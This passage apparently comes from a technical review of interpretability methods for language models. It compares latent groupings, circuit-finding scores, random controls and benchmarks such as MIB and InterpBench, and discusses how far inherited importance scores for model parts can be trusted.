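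In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group latents by how they behave on related prompts. A language model writes four or five variations of the original prompt, and fixed rules sort the latents by where they are most active. One latent seemed to respond to "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the variations, it was active on several function words just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)". Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

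To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another in Gemma-2-2B. To change the answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, they suppressed the Indiana groups and amplified the Minnesota ones, without holding attention fixed. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

They compared the groups with random latents from the same layers and with the most influential latents. In the table, "best setting" means the most successful of seven combinations of groups, with a search for a better strength where the standard one failed.

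| Question | Groups, one fixed setting | Groups, best setting | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups did best everywhere, but the comparison favours them because only they got a choice of seven combinations. Random latents got three draws and a search over strengths, and the most influential latents got only the search. The fixed setting allows a fairer comparison, and random latents succeeded there on at most 4.6% of pairs. For painters, the groups' lead over the most influential latents was not statistically significant on the 56 pairs where both were tested.

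Amplifying a group can also make an intervention less effective, even when the group has a sensible label. For books, amplifying the groups for the title and author at the standard strength worked on 66.7% of pairs. Also amplifying the group for the character named in the prompt reduced this to 5.6%.

In Patel and colleagues' experiment, switching off a group was a poor test of its label. Switching off random latents removed the original answer on 74 to 88% of pairs, often more reliably than switching off the chosen groups. This suggests that the rise from doubling a group was more informative than the fall from switching it off.

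For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo could also compare their groups with a graph that a person had grouped by hand. They tried to change the capitals of the 49 other states to Austin:

| Latents amplified | Successful swaps | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential latents | 6 of 49 | 100 |
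| Groups made by hand, labels shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The handmade groups did almost as well with far fewer latents, so many members of the automatic groups may be unnecessary for the swap. Dividing the credit equally within each group would give each latent about 1% in the automatic groups and 25% in the handmade ones.

Birardi and Paulo did not test each member on its own. Their closest experiment used 67 latents for Facebook to try to make the model name Mark Zuckerberg as the founder of other companies. Amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential latents never worked, while amplifying all 67 sometimes did. So the most influential latent is not enough alone, at least at the strengths they tried, which were 20 or more. Most successful swaps elsewhere used strengths of about 2.4 or 6.9. They also didn't remove single latents from the full set, so we can't tell which of the 67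 were necessary.

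## Which checks can show that an inherited score is false?

An inherited score depends on an assumption about how the network uses a part. One can test the consequences of that assumption without knowing the network's real mechanism. The table lists five checks. "Proposal" marks a check that nobody seems to have published as a test of inherited scores, although published methods make similar measurements.

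| Check | What it can reveal | What passes wrongly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the part while holding the unit fixed | An effect that bypasses the unit | A part that does nothing at all | Proposal |
| Swap the unit for a random one of equal size and activity | A score that owes little to this unit | A unit that every task needs | Published for circuits, proposal for inherited scores |
| Move the part to another context | A score that follows the context, not the part | An error common to both contexts | Published for circuits, proposal for inherited scores |
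| Repeat with other thresholds and dictionaries | A score that depends on the researcher's settings | An error that every setting shares | Published |
| Remove the part from the finished circuit | An idle part | Two parts that cancel | Published |

### Holding the unit fixed

In the first worked example, h = a + b + c and the output was 2h, with a = 6, b = 3 and c = 0. Suppose a also adds its value directly to the output, which is then 2h + a = 24. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 18. If we set a to zero but hold h at 9, the output still falls by 6. A third of a's effect therefore bypasses h, and a score that credits all 18 to a's role in h is wrong.

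A result of zero is harder to interpret. Part c also gives zero, but only because it does nothing on this input, so one also has to measure a part's effect with the unit free to change. Even then, two direct routes with opposite signs can cancel and look like no direct route. In a nonlinear network, the difference between the effects measured with the unit fixed and free isn't exactly the effect through the unit, so path patching is a better way to measure that effect.

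The closest published method comes from Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*. They patch a set of components M and hold some later components W, which they call *witnesses*, at their original values. With x as the original input, x′ as the counterfactual one and Y as the output, the effect is

$$Y(x, M(x), W(x)) - Y(x, M(x'), W(x))$$

This is the same as the check above when M is the part and W is its enclosing unit. The method's original purpose was to block self-repair. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, ordinary patching gave the Name Movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Patching with witnesses reversed the order, giving the Name Movers 1.16 and their backups 0.60.

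Holding components fixed doesn't always produce better circuits, though. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held every eligible witness fixed during a circuit search, the circuits they found scored worse on every measure they used, in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because those measures let backups respond normally.

### Replacing the unit with a random one

Suppose a latent inherits a score of 0.30 from its supernode. We could place it in 100 random groups that match the supernode in number of latents and total activity, and recompute its score in each. If the average is 0.28, almost any such group would have given the latent a similar score. The *HiPACE* study applied the same idea to general and specific latents, using randomised word families.

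*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a random control for whole circuits. The researchers studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. A task's circuit S consists of the components found in at least half of its examples' circuits. The researchers measured three properties:

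- *Consistency* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to S, the reuse measure from the discussion of splitting.
- *Necessity* compares ablating S with ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types, drawn from outside S.
- *Specificity* compares ablating S with ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

In symbols, with acc for accuracy on 200 new examples,

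$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random set removed}} - \text{acc}_{S\text{ removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

and the specificity gap is the fall in accuracy from removing S minus the average fall from removing another task's circuit. For example, accuracy might be 100% in the intact model, 90% without the random set and 30% without S. Necessity is then 0.6, which looks impressive. But if the other tasks' circuits lower accuracy by 68 points on average, the specificity gap is only 2 points.

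The real results resemble this example when the components are attention heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG is the gradient method described earlier, and RelP replaces its gradients with a signal from relevance propagation.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
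| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but they serve other tasks almost as much as their own. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (shared components divided by all components in either), more than the 0.23 overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

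Removing the components found only in one task's circuit usually hurt the other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its unique components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks but hardly recurred. In Gemma-2-2B, latent circuits resembled neuron circuits, with a specificity gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy and a consistency of 17.3%.

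A random control is too easy to beat, because a part can inherit importance from an MLP block that the model needs for nearly everything, and removing that block does far more damage than removing a random one. The part may still be in use, since models may well reuse general machinery across tasks, but its score is weak evidence that it does anything specific to this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3-1.7B. On four of five tasks, removing the circuit found by one version of EAP-IG damaged that task about as much as removing the best methods' circuits did. On three tasks, however, removing it damaged the other tasks even more.

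### Moving the part to another context

Suppose a method gives each word an equal share of its phrase's score. If "the awful film" scores −3 and "the great film" scores 3, then "the" gets −1 in the first phrase and 1 in the second. If removing "the" changes neither output, its score changed with the context even though it had no effect in either phrase.

A score can be right to change with context. "Good" should score differently after "not", because its measured effect changes too. A check therefore has to compare the change in the inherited score with the change in the measured effect. Comparing "the great film" with "the superb film" wouldn't reveal that "the" gets undeserved credit, because it gets the same credit in both.

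Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this check to whole circuits by testing each one on the other frequency bands. They found that circuits with different edges did the same job. This finding is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference, so they also trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Even so, on the copying task, the tests could not reliably detect accuracy advantages below about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

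### Changing the researcher's settings

According to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how it was tested by ablation. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. The gap of up to 85 points between two ways of testing the same ACDC circuits is a later example.

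Mahale extended the question from scores to circuits, using GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task. Mahale varied seven choices, with every option taken from published code: the search objective, the type of ablation, the counterfactual inputs, the evaluation measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

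Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. There were 2,492 circuits with 10 edges and 2,067 with 10,000. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge one, the two share only 0.1% of their combined edges.

The study also turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how large the circuit is. Two random combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Using a single evaluation measure reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

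Without the correction for size, random circuits looked more stable than real ones, with 67.7% disagreement. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component, so they all lead to the same statement. A random control should therefore match size in each comparison, not just on average.

Mahale argues that these circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because they succeeded on different examples. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so they may hardly capture the mechanism. At the sizes where accuracy reached 95%, kappa depends on which few examples the circuits get wrong. The result doesn't contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the search method fixed and found that neighbouring thresholds changed circuit size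 by a factor of two to three but changed transfer between bands by at most 5.5 points.

The same question about thresholds applies to attribution graphs. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) built one graph for each prompt, pruned it under several pairs of node and edge thresholds while keeping the dictionary fixed, and recorded how often each edge survived. With three pairs of thresholds, 2.5% of the edges that appeared at least once survived every time, while 73% appeared in fewer than half of the versions.

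These figures are almost no evidence about stability, because the three settings were nested, so each looser one kept everything that a stricter one kept. Even with a single fixed ranking, if we took the top 10, 100 and 400 edges, 2.5% of the 400 edges would appear in all three lists and 75% in only one.

Parekh points out that when settings are nested, the edges common to all of them are those of the strictest setting. Parekh therefore also used nine settings that combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by about a third on average. On Gemma-2-2B, the set of edges common to all nine circuits matched none of the nine on 42 of 50 prompts.

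Stable edges seem to matter. On 20 prompts, Parekh patched the nodes of the stable circuit with values from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output toward that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence scores. But the rank correlation between an edge's stability and its ablation effect was only 0.29. An edge survives pruning because its influence score is large, so an edge with a falsely large score survives too. In the earlier example, node s had no net effect but would remain at almost any threshold because it had the highest influence score.

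Changing the dictionary is a more demanding check because it changes the latents themselves. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but only for reuse and necessity. The researchers also repeated their main experiments with average values in place of zeros. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. Broad conclusions can therefore hold under a different ablation even when the scores for particular circuits change.

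### Benchmarks and known circuits

*MIB*, a shared benchmark, removes some of this freedom by fixing the tasks, the counterfactual inputs and the circuit sizes, and by keeping some test data private. It covers 12 combinations of four models with tasks such as Mary-and-John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It uses two measures. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1.

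CPR and CMD can disagree completely. Suppose faithfulness is 0 for every circuit up to half the size of the model and 2 for every larger one. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but CMD is also 1, far worse than the 0 those circuits would get. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it, because the largest circuit includes everything.

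Arora and colleagues ranked first on the leaderboard in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components, and moves the rest toward their counterfactual values. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does, so they may be poor descriptions of how the model produces the behaviour, even though they are very good at producing it.

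The CMD scores support that reading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated circuits released by Arora and colleagues on all 12 combinations, and their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92 for those circuits, compared with 0.24 for their own method. Arad and colleagues report that random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75 on a different test set in the 2025 shared task. Nikankin and colleagues' combined method scored 0.08 or less on eight of the nine combinations they entered.

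*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a component with a strong negative effect, because including that component in a small circuit lowers faithfulness. Both measures also weight circuit sizes evenly, so circuits in the larger half of the size range account for half the score. Arora and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues each propose a measure that gives small circuits more weight.

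These measures evaluate whole sets of parts, so they can't identify a false score for a particular part, but a test on a model with a known circuit can. *InterpBench* is a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to follow circuits they had specified in advance. In Arad and colleagues' results, EAP and its variants scored 0.71 to 0.81 on this part of the benchmark, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking.

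When the true circuit is known, one can also separate undeserved credit from missed parts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) did this for three methods on 16 such models. Missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 81% of those of the paper's own method. EAP-IG missed 1.65 edges per model on average and added 0.54 false ones. On these models, the methods missed parts that matter more often than they credited idle ones. That may not hold for ordinary language models, which are not trained to follow a particular circuit.

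### Why a faithful circuit can contain idle parts

Adding an idle part to a circuit can't lower the circuit's faithfulness. In the first worked example, the circuits {a, b} and {a, b, c} both reproduce the output of 18. The full network is also perfectly faithful, even though it includes idle parts. If we treat every member of a faithful circuit as important, c inherits importance from the circuit just as it did from h.

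*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a possible case in Gemma-2-2B. On the Mary-and-John task, 256 latents appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of latents, however, lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Belonging to the circuit was therefore poor evidence that the model needed the shared latents to choose the name. They may still have contributed, since accuracy can stay at 100% while the model becomes less confident, and other latents may have compensated for their removal.

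A *minimality* test looks for such parts by removing each member v from the circuit C and measuring the loss of faithfulness f:

$$f(C) - f(C \setminus \{v\})$$

The loss for c is zero, so c can be removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* credits a 2024 paper by Claudia Shi and colleagues with statistical tests for minimality, necessity and sufficiency.

Like other tests that remove one part at a time, this one would discard both inputs of an OR gate unless one retests the remaining parts after each removal. It would also keep two parts whose effects cancel out.

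Passing the test also doesn't show that the full model needs the part, because the search may already have dropped another part that does the same job.
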